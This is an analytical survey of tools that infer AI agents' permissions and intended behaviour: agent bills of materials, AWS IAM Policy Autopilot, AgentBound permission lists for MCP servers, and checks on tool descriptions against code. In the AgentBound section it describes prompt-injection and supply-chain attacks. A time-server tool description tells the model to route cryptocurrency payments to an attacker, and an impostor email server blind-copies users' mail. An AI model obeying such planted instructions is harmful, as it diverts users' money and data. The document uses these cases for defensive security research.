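AgentFlow can also turn its graph into a bill of materials, an inventory of the parts of a system. Companies already keep such inventories for ordinary software so that when someone discovers a flaw in a package, they can check whether they use it. *Software Bill of Materials for AI* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026) recommends a minimum list for AI systems, covering models, datasets, software and hardware, the flow of data between components, and security controls. The group considered adding the system's level of autonomy but decided not to make it a separate element. The list does include an "intended application area", such as healthcare or finance, but this describes an agent's purpose far too broadly to distinguish one that explains refunds from one that pays them.

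An agent bill of materials adds the parts that let a model act. *Inspect with AgBOM*, a draft from the software-security foundation OWASP, calls for a record of the agent's tools, memory, knowledge sources, tool servers and any other agents it has discovered. It also calls for updating the record whenever one of these is added, removed or changed, because a list generated once from source code would miss tools the agent picks up later.

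AgentFlow's version records which agent each part belongs to. Without that information, an inventory of the email example would list two agents, a search tool and an email tool, but wouldn't show that ResearchAgent has no email tool of its own. On a sample of 100 projects, AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 connections between them. A competing tool from Trusera listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, and no connections.

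Some important changes to an agent don't appear in its source code. *AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) uses the term "authority drift" for changes in what an agent is able or permitted to do, which can occur even when its model, code and software packages look the same. Suppose an administrator gives the refund agent's account permission to export customer lists. AgentFlow would produce the same graph as before, since the code could already reach `export_customers`, but an export that used to fail for lack of permission would now succeed. Switching off an approval step in a settings page could cause a similar change. AgentRiskBOM has fields for the scope of the agent's credentials, its tool permissions, its degree of autonomy, its memory, its logs and the actions that need human approval, so a reviewer can compare one version with the next.

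Dutta and Moharir filled in the inventory for 13 open-source agents and then made 33 changes to the entries, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step. Their software detected all 33 and classified each correctly. Declared changes like these are easy to find, because the software compares the same fields that the researchers edited. The test did not check whether anyone would update the inventory after changing a real agent, and Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the method depends on accurate declarations.

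### A draft specification from the graph

An analyst could convert the graph of the email example into a short draft:

```
ResearchAgent may call web_search and hand over to OpsAgent.
OpsAgent may call send_email, but only after approval.
Neither agent may call any other tool.
```

The second line is the most useful because it contains a condition on order that a tester can check against a trace, and there is some reason to think that a person wanted it. The third line is safe to infer only if AgentFlow has found every tool. Enforcing it would still be sensible, because if it blocks a tool that the analysis missed, someone will have to decide whether the agent should have that tool. The word "may" in the first line has weaker support, because the code shows only that these actions are possible.

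The draft also doesn't limit who may receive an email or what the email may contain, and it doesn't require the program to do anything. ResearchAgent could find the updates, never notify Alice, and still comply with all three lines. The obligation to notify her comes from the user's request, so no further detail about the program's structure would supply it.

Records of a run can explain more about an individual action than a static inventory of the agent's components can. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, point out that an agent may delete a file because a user asked it to or because it read a document that an attacker had tampered with. The inventory looks the same in both cases. Their format, Agent-BOM, therefore lists the components along with the goals, context and reasoning recorded during the run. This can help an investigator trace a deletion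 to its source, but the investigator still needs to know whose requests the agent was supposed to follow.

A bill of materials can include an agent's purpose if someone writes one. AgentRiskBOM has a field for it, next to the name of the agent's owner. According to OWASP CycloneDX's *CycloneDX v2.0 Coming Soon*, the next version of this widely used inventory standard is due in fall 2026. It will connect business objectives to use cases and requirements, and it will keep an agent's declared behavior separate from its observed behavior. A graph like AgentFlow's could help check the declared behavior. If the owner describes an agent as a research assistant that never contacts anyone, but the graph contains a route to `send_email`, the owner has to decide whether to correct the description or the program.

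## IAM Policy Autopilot: cloud permissions derived from an application's calls

AgentFlow's graph ends at the tools an agent can call. Many of those tools then ask a cloud service to store a file or query a database. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Identity and Access Management (IAM) system denies every request unless a policy permits it, so someone has to write a policy for each application, choosing from more than 20,000 actions in over 400 services. *IAM Policy Autopilot* (Filieri, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source AWS tool that drafts the policy from the application's source code. The researchers could compare these drafts with policies that developers had written by hand.

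### From a call to a policy

The paper's main example is a small function that uploads a file to S3, AWS's file storage. In outline, it makes one call to AWS:

```
send(new PutObjectCommand({ Bucket: env.BUCKET_NAME, Key: fileName, Body: content }))
```

Autopilot first searches the code for patterns such as `new PutObjectCommand(...)`. An operation's name doesn't always identify the service, because about 9% of operation names belong to more than one service, and 256 services have an operation called `TagResource`. In Python, Autopilot also checks the arguments. Both S3 and a video service called MediaStore have a `put_object` operation, but only S3's takes arguments named `Bucket` (a bucket is a named container for files) and `Key`.

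Some method names remain ambiguous. PyPI's *IAM Policy Autopilot*, the project's page on the public index of Python packages, gives the example of `listAccounts`, which can lead Autopilot to add permissions for both an account-management service and an online-meeting service. Users can avoid this by specifying which services the application uses.

The next step is to add the operations that AWS services request from one another. If a bucket encrypts its files, S3 asks AWS's key management service (KMS) for an encryption key during the upload, and the application needs permission for that request too. One such request can trigger another, so Autopilot repeats the step until nothing new appears. If O is the set of operations in the code and F(o) is the set that operation o can trigger directly, then:

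D₀ = O

Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {every operation in F(o), for each o in Dₖ}

The process stops when Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ, which must happen eventually because AWS has a finite number of operations. In the example, D₀ contains only the S3 upload, D₁ adds the KMS operation `GenerateDataKey`, and D₂ is the same as D₁. Autopilot then looks up the permissions for each operation in an AWS reference and writes the policy. In simplified form:

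```
allow s3:PutObject and five related actions, on any object in any bucket
allow kms:GenerateDataKey, on any key, if the request comes through S3
```

Encryption is set in the deployment code that creates the bucket, not in the upload function. Autopilot adds the encryption permission for every S3 upload, so it did not need to find that setting. AWS's launch post, *IAM Policy Autopilot*, explains that this lets the application work from the first deployment however the bucket is configured. The second line of the policy therefore comes from general knowledge of AWS, and it would be there even if this bucket used no KMS key. AWS says the drafts "prioritize functionality over minimal permissions".

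Autopilot can give a reason for every entry. For the S3 permissions, it gives the file and line number of the call, and for the KMS permission, it gives the chain of requests that leads from that call to the encryption key. A reviewer can use these reasons to check why the code needs a permission, but not to learn why anyone wanted the application to upload files.

### Ten small applications

Filieri and colleagues first tested Autopilot on ten small, AI-generated applications, each in four languages. They also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write policies for the same applications. Anthropic has since released stronger models.

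To measure how much each policy allowed beyond what was necessary, the researchers built a minimal policy for each application. They started with a working policy and removed actions until removing any more would make the application fail. The over-permission factor is the number of actions in a policy divided by the number in the minimal policy. Precision is also measured against the minimal policy.

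| Source of the policy | Policy was sufficient | Mean over-permission factor | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot (Go, Java, TypeScript) | 9 of 10 applications | 2.2 | 50–51% |
| Autopilot (Python) | 9 of 10 applications | 4.4 | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19–90% of runs, depending on the prompt | about 1.45 | 69–70% |
| iamfast, an earlier analyzer | 1 of 10 applications | 0.8 | 93% |
| Best choice of ready-made AWS policies | chosen to cover the minimal policy | 51 | 14% |

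The ready-made policies come from AWS's catalog of 1,473 policies for common uses. An optimizer chose the combination with the fewest actions that still covered the minimal policy, and a person choosing by hand would probably do worse. Some surplus is useful because one missing action can stop an application. Nearly everything in iamfast's policies was necessary, but they worked for only one of the ten applications.

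Autopilot failed on only one application, which queried Redshift, AWS's data warehouse. The query triggers a request for database credentials, but Autopilot's list of which operations trigger which others didn't include this link. AWS experts compile that list by hand, and they have since added the link.

Claude's results depended on the prompt. With no guidance on resource names, it often left placeholders such as `${BucketName}` in the policy, and 25% of its policies worked. When the prompt told it to replace missing names with wildcards, which match any name, 90% worked. Adding irrelevant project files to the two best prompts lowered their success rates to 83% and 88%. For one application, nearly every run omitted the permission for an encryption key. Autopilot takes indirect requirements of this kind from its list.

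The factor depends on the definition of a minimal policy, which here means the permissions the application needed to pass its test runs, determined without asking what its developers wanted it to do. If the shop's refund agent were tested on its thousand recorded requests, the same procedure would drop `delete_customer` and keep `run_sql`, as a specification copied from the traces does.

The baseline also favors Autopilot on recall. For the nine applications where Autopilot's policy worked, the researchers produced the minimal policy by trimming Autopilot's own, which guaranteed 100% recall on those nine. Autopilot's average recall of 97% therefore adds little to the fact that nine policies worked. A different starting policy might also have led to a different minimal one, since Xu found that some tasks have several minimal policies.

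### A working chatbot

The second test used an open-source chatbot that answers questions using stored documents. It has 18 entry points, or handlers, each of which does one job, such as importing files or deleting a workspace. The researchers left out two handlers that needed processors they could not obtain, three that run only on a schedule, and the one that runs agents, which requires software they had not set up. The test therefore gives no direct evidence about the handler most relevant to agents.

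For each of the other 12, they replaced the developers' policy on the live system with Autopilot's, ran a set of realistic requests and checked for denied permissions. Eleven handlers worked. The twelfth, which receives most of the chatbot's requests, failed in 12 of 16 scenarios because it could not read its own settings. It reads them through a utility library that makes the AWS call, and Autopilot detects only direct calls.

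When the prompt suggested wildcards, Claude's policies also worked for 11 of the 12 handlers in all five trials. For the remaining handler, Claude included the permission that Autopilot had missed, but the handler still failed in four of the five trials. Claude had restricted the permission to names containing "ConfigParameter", a sensible guess, but the deployment software had generated a name containing "SharedConfig".

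Calls hidden in libraries are likely to be common in agents, because developers often use a framework to connect agents to external services. Autopilot also misses calls when a program chooses the operation at runtime. If an agent had a general tool that let the model name any AWS operation, Autopilot would find no specific operation in the source code.

Even a correctly identified call can be a poor guide to what an agent will do. The Redshift operation in the first test, `ExecuteStatement`, runs whatever database command the application sends. If the refund agent's `run_sql` used it, the policy would contain the same action whether the agent was reading old orders or deleting them. The database's own permissions would have to set any finer limit.

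### The developers' policies as evidence of intent

The chatbot's developers had already written policies for its handlers, so the second test could use those for comparison instead of a minimal policy.

| Handler | Actions in Autopilot's policy | Actions in the developers' policy |
|---|---|---|
| Create a workspace (Aurora) | 60 | 22 |
| Create a workspace (OpenSearch) | 60 | 23 |
| Delete a workspace | 60 | 79 |
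| Handle LangChain requests | 70 | 339 |
| Eight others | 336 | 474 |
| **All twelve** | **586** | **937** |

The developers' policies contain 937 actions and Autopilot's contain 586, which is 37% fewer. The paper's abstract gives the reduction as about 60%, but that is how many more actions the developers granted than Autopilot did. The LangChain handler accounts for 269 of the developers' 351 extra actions. Without it, the totals are 598 and 516, and Autopilot's policies are 14% smaller.

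These figures compare only the lengths of the lists, so they cannot show how many of the developers' choices Autopilot recovered. In the individual rows, Autopilot gave 60 actions to each of five handlers, including two that create workspaces and one that deletes them, probably because all five use the same shared library. The developers gave the two creating handlers far fewer actions than the deleting one, and the creating handlers never ran some of the library code that Autopilot had counted. The developers' policies seem to reflect knowledge of each handler's job that was missing from the analysis.

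The extra actions that the developers allowed are harder to interpret. Some may be needed by code that the test scenarios didn't run, in which case they are intended, like the refund agent's rare erasures. Others come from ready-made AWS policies that the developers attached whole, so perhaps nobody considered those actions individually.

In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analyzed 789 open-source applications built on AWS Lambda, a service that runs small functions on demand. The median application had nine permissions and, according to their static analysis, needed one. In 88.6% of the applications, a single policy covered every function. One task-list application had five functions that each needed one database permission, but the shared policy gave all five the same six permissions, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

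Their case studies suggest several reasons for the surplus. One application had 126 permissions for an image-recognition service that its code never called, left over from a feature the developers had removed or never built. In another, 517 of 570 permissions were for a deployment product that the running functions did not need. Developers also used wildcards such as `s3:*`, which grants every S3 action. An unused permission can therefore reflect an abandoned plan or a wish to save time.

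Yeboah-Duako and Datta treat the developers' policy as an upper bound. They discard any inferred permission that the developers did not grant, assuming that the existing policy already lets the application work. This is reasonable because a policy covers whatever someone was prepared to allow or did not bother to exclude, which is usually more than anyone wanted the application to do. A missing permission is weak evidence of a prohibition, because AWS denies access by default and a permission can be missing without anyone having decided to withhold it. Developers who review a generated list entry by entry, as some have done for tool servers, provide better evidence because they have to consider each permission.

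### Resource names and conditions

An AWS policy also specifies which resources an action may affect and under what conditions. The over-permission factor excludes both, because a policy could name any number of resources or conditions. A policy with a perfect factor of 1 could still let an application write to every bucket in the company's account.

Autopilot's policy for the upload function allows any bucket because the code takes the bucket's name from a setting, `BUCKET_NAME`, that gets its value at deployment. The name may be in another file. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot adds Java support and Terraform-aware policy generation* (2026), the tool can now look it up in files for Terraform, a program that sets up cloud infrastructure from written definitions. According to AWS's *IAM Policy Autopilot now supports Terraform plan files* (2026), it can also generate policies for deploying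 the infrastructure itself, with specific names "when possible".

*ALPS* (Shin, Kim and Lee, 2026) instead traces resource names through the application's code. It reports complete results for 94.8% of 8,322 cloud functions, although its counts for each platform and language add up to 96%. Most failures involved names supplied by a user or another service at run time, or calls that require a wildcard, such as listing a bucket's contents. These percentages measure how often the analysis could identify a resource, not whether the function was supposed to use it. Resources are likely to be harder to identify for agents than for ordinary functions, because the model often takes a file name or customer number from the user's message.

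Conditions are harder still to infer. Autopilot writes them only for requests between services, such as the rule that a request for an encryption key must come through S3. Other conditions might restrict an action to certain hours or network addresses. Filieri and colleagues consider it infeasible to generate these fully automatically because they depend so much on the application. If the shop's managers wanted refunds to go out only during office hours, when someone could deal with mistakes, the code that records a refund would look the same.

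## AgentBound: permission lists for tool servers, checked by their developers

The chatbot developers' own policies were an uncertain standard for judging the inferred ones. A more direct check is to ask developers whether an inferred permission list is right. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) did this for tool servers in *AgentBound*. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024.

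Many tool servers run on the user's computer with all of the user's privileges, so a server meant only to look up the weather could also read the user's private keys. AgentBound gives each server a list of permissions, much as Android does for apps. It runs the server in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks anything not on the list.

### From code to a permission list

The permissions come from a fixed vocabulary of 18, which covers files, the operating system, the network, devices such as cameras, and a few other things such as the clipboard. For a server that fetches web pages, the result is short. In simplified form:

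```
description: "MCP server allows fetching content from arbitrary websites."
permissions: network.client
```

The permission `network.client` allows outgoing connections. A server that works with local files would have `filesystem.read` and `filesystem.write` instead.

To produce such a list, a small language model, GPT-5 mini, reads the server's code and documentation, then drafts a description and the smallest set of permissions the server needs, with a reason for each. An automatic check rejects permissions that are outside the vocabulary or lack a reason. Because the model's output varies, GPT-5 mini writes five drafts, and a larger model, GPT-5, merges them into one list with access to the code. For some of the lists that developers later accepted, the drafts had included unneeded permissions, such as capturing the screen or running commands, which the merging step removed.

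Bühler and colleagues generated permission lists for 296 popular servers twice, once with their own vocabulary and once with Android's, for a total of $99.25, or about 17 cents per list. Android's vocabulary led to mistakes. Some servers control a phone connected to the computer, and the model gave them permission to read text messages or use a camera. These servers need permission to run commands on the computer instead. The choice of vocabulary therefore affects what a model infers, even from the same code.

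The models infer broad permissions, such as `filesystem.read`, which does not specify a folder. When the server starts, the sandbox asks the user to approve particular folders, web addresses and settings. Developers can fill in values that never change, such as the address of the only online service a server uses.

The vocabulary would also leave out most of the differences between the refund agent's tools. If the shop offered them through a tool server, the permission list might have the same two entries whether the server could delete customers or only read orders: one for a network connection and one for a password in the server's settings.

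### What the developers answered

The researchers posted lists for 96 of the servers as GitHub issues, which are public messages to a project's maintainers. In each issue, they explained that software had generated the list and asked whether the permissions were correct and complete. Developers accepted 17 lists, rejected 4, and were still discussing another 4. The other 71 issues got no answer.

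The paper's headline accuracy of 80.9% means that developers accepted 17 of the 21 lists they judged. With so few verdicts, the true rate among projects like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 92%. The 75 lists without a verdict add much more uncertainty, since the accuracy would be 96% if all of them were right and 18% if all were wrong. Bühler and colleagues attribute the missing answers to differences in project activity and maintainer availability, and acknowledge that this may bias the result.

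A non-response rate this high is unusual. *What Drives Issue Resolution Speed?* (2025) found that 11% of 21,166 issues in scientific workflow projects received no response. *What Do Users Ask in Open-Source AI Repositories?* (2023) found a rate of 12% for open-source AI projects. *What About Our Bug?* (Saeidi, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) found that in the median project among 500 widely used JavaScript packages, maintainers resolved 70% of the bug reports that were their responsibility. But maintainers learn from a bug report that something is broken, while checking an unrequested permission list is work for a security system they may never use.

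The lists also came from software, and bots' proposed code changes tend to get slower responses than people's and are accepted less often. *AIDev* (2026) notes that maintainers suffer from notification fatigue. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026), maintainers had closed most of the proposals they marked as AI slop without comment or review. Maintainers may likewise have dismissed a permission list without reading it, so the 71 non-responses are not evidence that the lists were right or wrong.

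Even an acceptance is limited evidence of intent. In the issues, developers were asked whether the list missed a permission "that the server is using", which they could answer from the code. A developer who regretted making a server read the user's whole home folder would still have to agree that `filesystem.read` belongs on the list. Many acceptances were also very brief, such as "It's accurate, thanks", and don't show how closely the developer had looked.

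One developer objected that a server did not need `filesystem.read` because it communicated only with online services. The generator had made a simple mistake about the code. Another developer objected to the permission to read environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and access keys, and wanted the server to have access only to the variables it used. Bühler and colleagues agreed, and noted that the sandbox asks the user about specific variables when the server runs. In this case, the generator had chosen the right entry, but the permission vocabulary could not express a limit that narrow.

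Some developers suggested separating required permissions from optional ones. This distinction is hard to infer from code, because code for a server's main job and code for a minor extra can look equally important. A developer knows which features a user could switch off without making the server useless.

Few evaluations of such tools involve developers. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, also infer permission categories from tool servers' code. They tested their software on a benchmark of attacks and on deliberately vulnerable servers. These tests can show whether the software detects risky operations, but not whether a developer would approve of them.

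### Forty-eight lists written by hand

For a second test, two of the AgentBound researchers wrote their own permission lists for 48 of the 96 servers. Each took 24 servers and spent about 20 minutes per server reading the code and documentation. The generated lists matched theirs on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions (96.4%), each about one permission for one server. That total implies 17 permissions per server, one fewer than in the published vocabulary. Since only one person read each server, the test does not show how often two careful readers would disagree.

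The 96.4% overstates how good the generator is, because most of the decisions are easy. Hardly any tool server needs Bluetooth or a microphone, and each correct omission counts toward the score. Of the 296 generated lists, 83% included outgoing connections, 80% reading environment variables, 74% reading files, 49% writing files and 31% accepting incoming connections. The remaining permissions were much rarer. These frequencies imply that an average list has about four permissions, so roughly 13 of the 17 decisions for each server are "no".

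A method that doesn't use the code is therefore a useful comparison. Apart from AgentBound's 96%, the figures below are rough estimates that assume permissions were about as common among the 48 servers as among the 296.

| Method | Entries correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An empty list for every server | 78% | undefined | 0% |
| The three most common permissions for every server | 88% | 79% | 62% |
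| AgentBound's generator | 96% | 97% | 89% |

The generator is clearly better than a fixed list, but its accuracy is only about eight percentage points higher. Recall shows its weakness better, since the generator missed about one in nine of the permissions the researchers thought necessary.

The paper reports a different precision (0.94) and recall (0.96), but these do not fit its own error count. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were omissions and 6 were additions, so recall must be lower than precision.

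Of the 48 generated lists, 28 were identical to the handwritten ones, 14 differed by one permission, and the worst lacked four. Even one missing permission may stop a server from working. If only identical lists count as correct, the generator succeeded for 58% of servers. That is well below the 81% of lists that developers accepted, although the developers were also judging whole lists.

### Omissions that no developer reported

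The two tests differ most on omissions. The researchers found 23 missing permissions, while the developers reported none, so recall in the developers' test is given as 100%. At least 14 of the 48 generated lists must have lacked a permission, because 20 lists contained errors and the six additions can account for at most six of those. At that rate, about six of the 21 lists that developers judged would be incomplete, and the chance that all 21 were complete would be less than one in a thousand.

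The developers may have answered mainly when a list was short and easy to confirm. The researchers may also have included permissions that developers consider unnecessary. But quite possibly the developers did not notice what was missing. All 48 servers were among the 96 that received an issue, so comparing the two verdicts on each server could help distinguish these explanations.

Missing entries are harder to notice than unnecessary ones. A developer can find an unnecessary permission by questioning each of the four or so on the list, but to find a missing one they have to think through everything the server does and compare it with a vocabulary of permissions they have probably never seen before. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) found a similar weakness in people who were shown fault trees, diagrams that organize the ways in which something can go wrong. They were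 "quite insensitive" to what had been left out. Developers know their own servers well, which should help, but a developer replying quickly to an unexpected GitHub issue isn't reviewing the list thoroughly.

To measure how often developers notice a missing permission, researchers could remove one that the server certainly needs from some of the lists. Until someone does this, a developer's approval is better evidence that the listed permissions are needed than that the list is complete.

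Running the server in the sandbox can also reveal omissions, because the sandbox blocks any action that the list doesn't permit. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with narrower limits, which specify the folders each tool may use. Its system infers the limits from a tool's description, arguments and code, and from how the server starts. It then makes one harmless call inside the sandbox to check that the tool still works, and one malicious call that tries to read a planted file outside the limits.

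The tests confirmed 150 cases in which a tool would go beyond its inferred limits and the sandbox would stop it. One involved `git_add`, a tool in Anthropic's server for the version-control program Git. The tool is supposed to add files from a project's folder, but it also accepted files from elsewhere, so an attacker could use it to expose a private key. The developers have since fixed this. A permission such as `filesystem.read` would have allowed the tool to read files outside the folder unless someone had also specified the folder.

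The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how accurate the inferred limits were. One successful call shows that a limit is loose enough for that call, but the limit could still block a feature the call did not use, or allow access to folders the tool has no reason to read. They also rank the evidence for where a limit should be. A folder someone selected when starting the server is strong evidence, as is a check a developer wrote to keep the tool inside a folder. A name such as `read_build_log` is weak evidence, because it does not show where the logs are supposed to be.

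### Harmful actions that fit the list

A complete and accurate permission list can still allow an agent to do harm. Bühler and colleagues tested their sandbox on several malicious tool servers, including a Google Maps server that secretly replaced the address of Google's service with an attacker's. The sandbox blocked the connection because it allowed only Google's address. The general permission `network.client` alone would not have blocked it, since it covers connections to any address.

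The sandbox could not stop an attack that used a server for telling the time. The attacker had added an instruction to the description of the server's tool, telling the model to redirect any cryptocurrency payment through a "privacy proxy" whose address the attacker supplied. An agent's model reads the descriptions of all its tools, so the instruction could affect how the model used a separate payment server. When the user asked for a payment, the model could call the payment tool as usual but enter the attacker's address as the recipient.

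Neither server would exceed its permissions. The time server would only tell the time, and the payment server would connect to its usual service to make a payment. The permission list allows payments but does not limit them to the person the user wanted to pay. Bühler and colleagues concede that AgentBound cannot prevent attacks that stay within the declared permissions. Other researchers have measured how often tool descriptions are misleading, but the same problem would arise if the wrong address came from an email or from the model's own mistake.

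A stricter sandbox could allow payments only to approved recipients. That would stop this attack, but someone would have to supply the list of recipients, which might change with every request. The equivalent rule for the refund agent would be that a refund must go to the card that paid for the order. This rule compares two values, so no list of permissions or approved addresses could express it.

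A similar attack has happened outside the laboratory. Postmark, an email company, warned that someone had published a tool server called `postmark-mcp` that impersonated it. The impostor released 15 versions to build trust, then added code to version 1.0.16 that secretly blind-copied users' emails to an outsider. An email server needs permission to send email, and a blind copy only adds a recipient. A permission list generated from an earlier version would therefore probably fit the malicious one too.

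In this case, a model or a careful reader could have found the extra recipient in the code. AgentBound's vocabulary has no entry for such a recipient, but the short description at the top of each list could have revealed the problem, since a server described as sending the user's emails has no reason to copy them to a stranger. The description also comes closer than the rest of AgentBound's output to stating what a server is for, but both evaluations scored only the permissions.

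## When a tool's description and its code disagree

AgentBound's models wrote a description of each server after reading its code. Most tools already have a description that the developer supplied for the agent's model, and anyone inferring an agent's job from its tools is likely to start there. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, tested whether such descriptions are true.

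The paper's opening example is a tool described as a weather lookup. Its code also saves the city in a history of the user's queries, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. An agent's model cannot discover this when it chooses a tool, because it receives the tool's definition but not its code. It may also act on a misleading description within seconds, whereas a phone user who reads a misleading app store description can hesitate before installing the app.

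### What counts as an inconsistency

Shi and colleagues distinguish a tool's function, which is the task it performs, from its effects on its surroundings. Φ_claim is the function a reader would expect from the description, and Φ_act is the function in the code. Ψ_claim is the set of effects that the description discloses, and Ψ_act is the set that the code produces. A tool is inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim

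A tool is inconsistent if the function in its description differs from the one its code implements, or if the code has an effect that the description leaves out. The description may mention effects that the code doesn't have, so a needless warning about disk use does not make a tool inconsistent.

The definition has seven subtypes, which the researchers illustrate with a tool that searches for files:

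| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Searches local files and cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches only local files |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches local files by name |
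| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | Indexes the whole disk before searching |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | Gives every user full access to the folder, then searches |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

An ambiguous description leaves the tool's function unclear but doesn't contradict the code, since searching is one way to "process" files. The subtypes also overlap. A search of cloud storage has to send the file name to a remote server, so the tool with an undeclared function could also count as data leakage.

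### Asking the question both ways

The researchers' checker, DCIChecker, works on tool servers written in Python. It finds each tool's description and the function behind it, then follows that function's calls to other code in the same project, up to three levels deep. It skips routine libraries, such as those for arithmetic, and separately lists sensitive calls, such as those that use the network, read environment variables or run commands. Three levels should cover most of what a tool does, because only 4.7% of the calls at the third level led to more of the project's own code.

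Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, then compares the description with this code. One prompt asks whether the two are consistent, and another whether they are inconsistent. Both require the model to name the subtype of any problem it finds. If the answers differ, even only on the subtype, a third prompt gives the model both explanations, asks it to decide, and tells it to distinguish real violations from trivial complaints.

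The researchers reviewed 400 of the checker's verdicts on real tools by hand and concluded that 197 of the tools were inconsistent. They then compared the full procedure with each question on its own:

| Question to the model | Tools flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are they consistent? | 97 | 96% | 47% |
| Are they inconsistent? | 250 | 79% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 200 | 96% | 97% |

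Given the same code, the model missed over half of the inconsistent tools when prompted to check whether the description and code agreed, and none when prompted to check whether they disagreed. The full procedure needed arbitration for 153 of the 400 tools.

The prompts also differed in their instructions. The consistency prompt told the model to focus on whether the functions matched, while the inconsistency prompt told it to look for "any evidence" of a deviation, so the results may reflect how strict the instructions were as well as the wording of the question. The choice of test cases also matters, because planted errors were apparently much easier to notice than real ones. Asking only the consistency question caught 92% of 280 artificial inconsistencies, which a model wrote and a person selected.

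In *CASCADE*, Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026) found that wording had the opposite effect. They asked GPT-4.1 mini about 71 Java functions whose developers had later corrected the documentation. The model flagged 67% of them as inconsistent when asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, but only 54% when asked whether there was an inconsistency. From the model's explanations, the researchers concluded that the consistency question led it to flag style or missing error handling, while the inconsistency question led it to look for a specific wrong word or line. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it is unclear what reversed the effect.

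Asking a model to explain and fix problems in code also changes its verdict on whether the code is correct. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), models judged whether short programs met written requirements. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct programs when asked only for a yes or no, and 73% when also asked to explain and fix any problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share rose from 26% to 36%. In 14% of the mistaken rejections across all the models and benchmarks, the model had added a requirement that was not in the text. If a behavioral specification included such a requirement, readers could mistake it for something the developer wanted.

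A model can also report too many omissions as inconsistencies. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) found that with standard prompts, Llama 3.1 flagged 90–97% of 1,991 functions as inconsistent with their documentation, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91%. Many of the reported inconsistencies were details missing from the documentation, which is normal because documentation is meant to be shorter than code. When the researchers had the model categorize the inconsistencies and discarded those about omissions, the share of flagged functions fell to 14–19%.

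That filter would be risky for tool descriptions because it could discard an undisclosed upload along with the trivial omissions. But without some filter, nearly every tool would fail. DCIChecker uses the model to classify which omissions matter, and the result seems to depend partly on the prompt's wording.

### Inconsistent tools in the survey

Shi and colleagues ran the checker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers. It flagged 1,907 tools, or 9.9%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 2,170 tools had no description, so the checker flagged 11.2% of the tools that had one. Some developers may not realize where descriptions come from. If they don't write one separately, the standard Python toolkit uses the comment at the top of the function. If there is no comment, the model receives no description.

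The most common fault was overclaiming, found in 35% of the flagged tools. Overall, three-quarters of the flagged tools had a mismatched function and a quarter had undeclared effects. The faults were also concentrated on certain servers. The 183 servers that had at least three flagged tools accounted for 60% of the total. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on the same server share templates and writing habits, which would spread the same fault across them.

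The survey probably missed more inconsistent tools than a recall of 97% implies, because the hand-checked sample contained equal numbers of "consistent" and "inconsistent" verdicts, while the full survey had about eight times as many "consistent" ones. AgentFlow's audit had a similar problem, but for the survey the sizes of both groups are known.

The reviewers found 8 errors among the 200 "inconsistent" verdicts and 5 among the 200 "consistent" ones. At those rates, about 1,831 of the 1,907 flagged tools were inconsistent, and the checker missed about 378 inconsistent tools among the other 15,123. This gives a recall of 1,831/(1,831 + 378), or 83%. Because the estimate depends on only five misses, the true recall could plausibly be from about 68% to 92%. The same error rates suggest that about 13% of tools with a description are inconsistent.

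The same adjustment lowers precision more for the inconsistency question alone. At least 45 of its 53 false alarms involved tools that the full checker had labeled consistent. Scaled up to the survey, that would be about 3,400 false alarms, compared with about 2,200 truly inconsistent tools, so the question's precision would be below 40%.

For the great majority of tools, then, the description roughly matches the code, so it is a convenient summary of what the tool can do. It is not evidence that a particular agent should use the tool. For example, "Runs any SQL query" would accurately describe the refund agent's `run_sql`, but the shop's managers never wanted the agent to use it.

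### Which side carries the intent

When a tool's description and its code conflict, an analyst has to decide which one to put in the specification. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) defines a fault as a discrepancy between the intended requirements and the implemented function. By that definition, code that conflicts with its description isn't necessarily faulty, because the description may misstate the requirements.

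In *iComment*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) studied the same problem in ordinary programs. Their tool extracted rules from programmers' comments and checked whether the code followed them. According to a comment in Linux, callers of a certain function had to hold a lock first, but some code called the function without it. The developers confirmed that the code was wrong and fixed it. In Mozilla, the researchers found a nearly identical comment and violation, but this time a developer replied, "I should have removed that comment". The two mismatches looked alike, so an outsider could not have told from the comment and the code which one to correct.

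The researchers found 60 such conflicts and judged that the code was wrong in 33 and the comment in 27. Developers had confirmed 19 of these judgments when the paper appeared. The tool made a first guess by counting how many of the relevant places in the code followed the comment. If more than about 80% did, it marked the code that didn't as the likely error. Otherwise it tended to mark the comment, because programmers test code but cannot test comments. Like Engler and colleagues' method, this needs many places where the same rule applies. A tool's description usually applies to a single function, so there are no other places to compare, and an analyst has to consider how the conflict arose.

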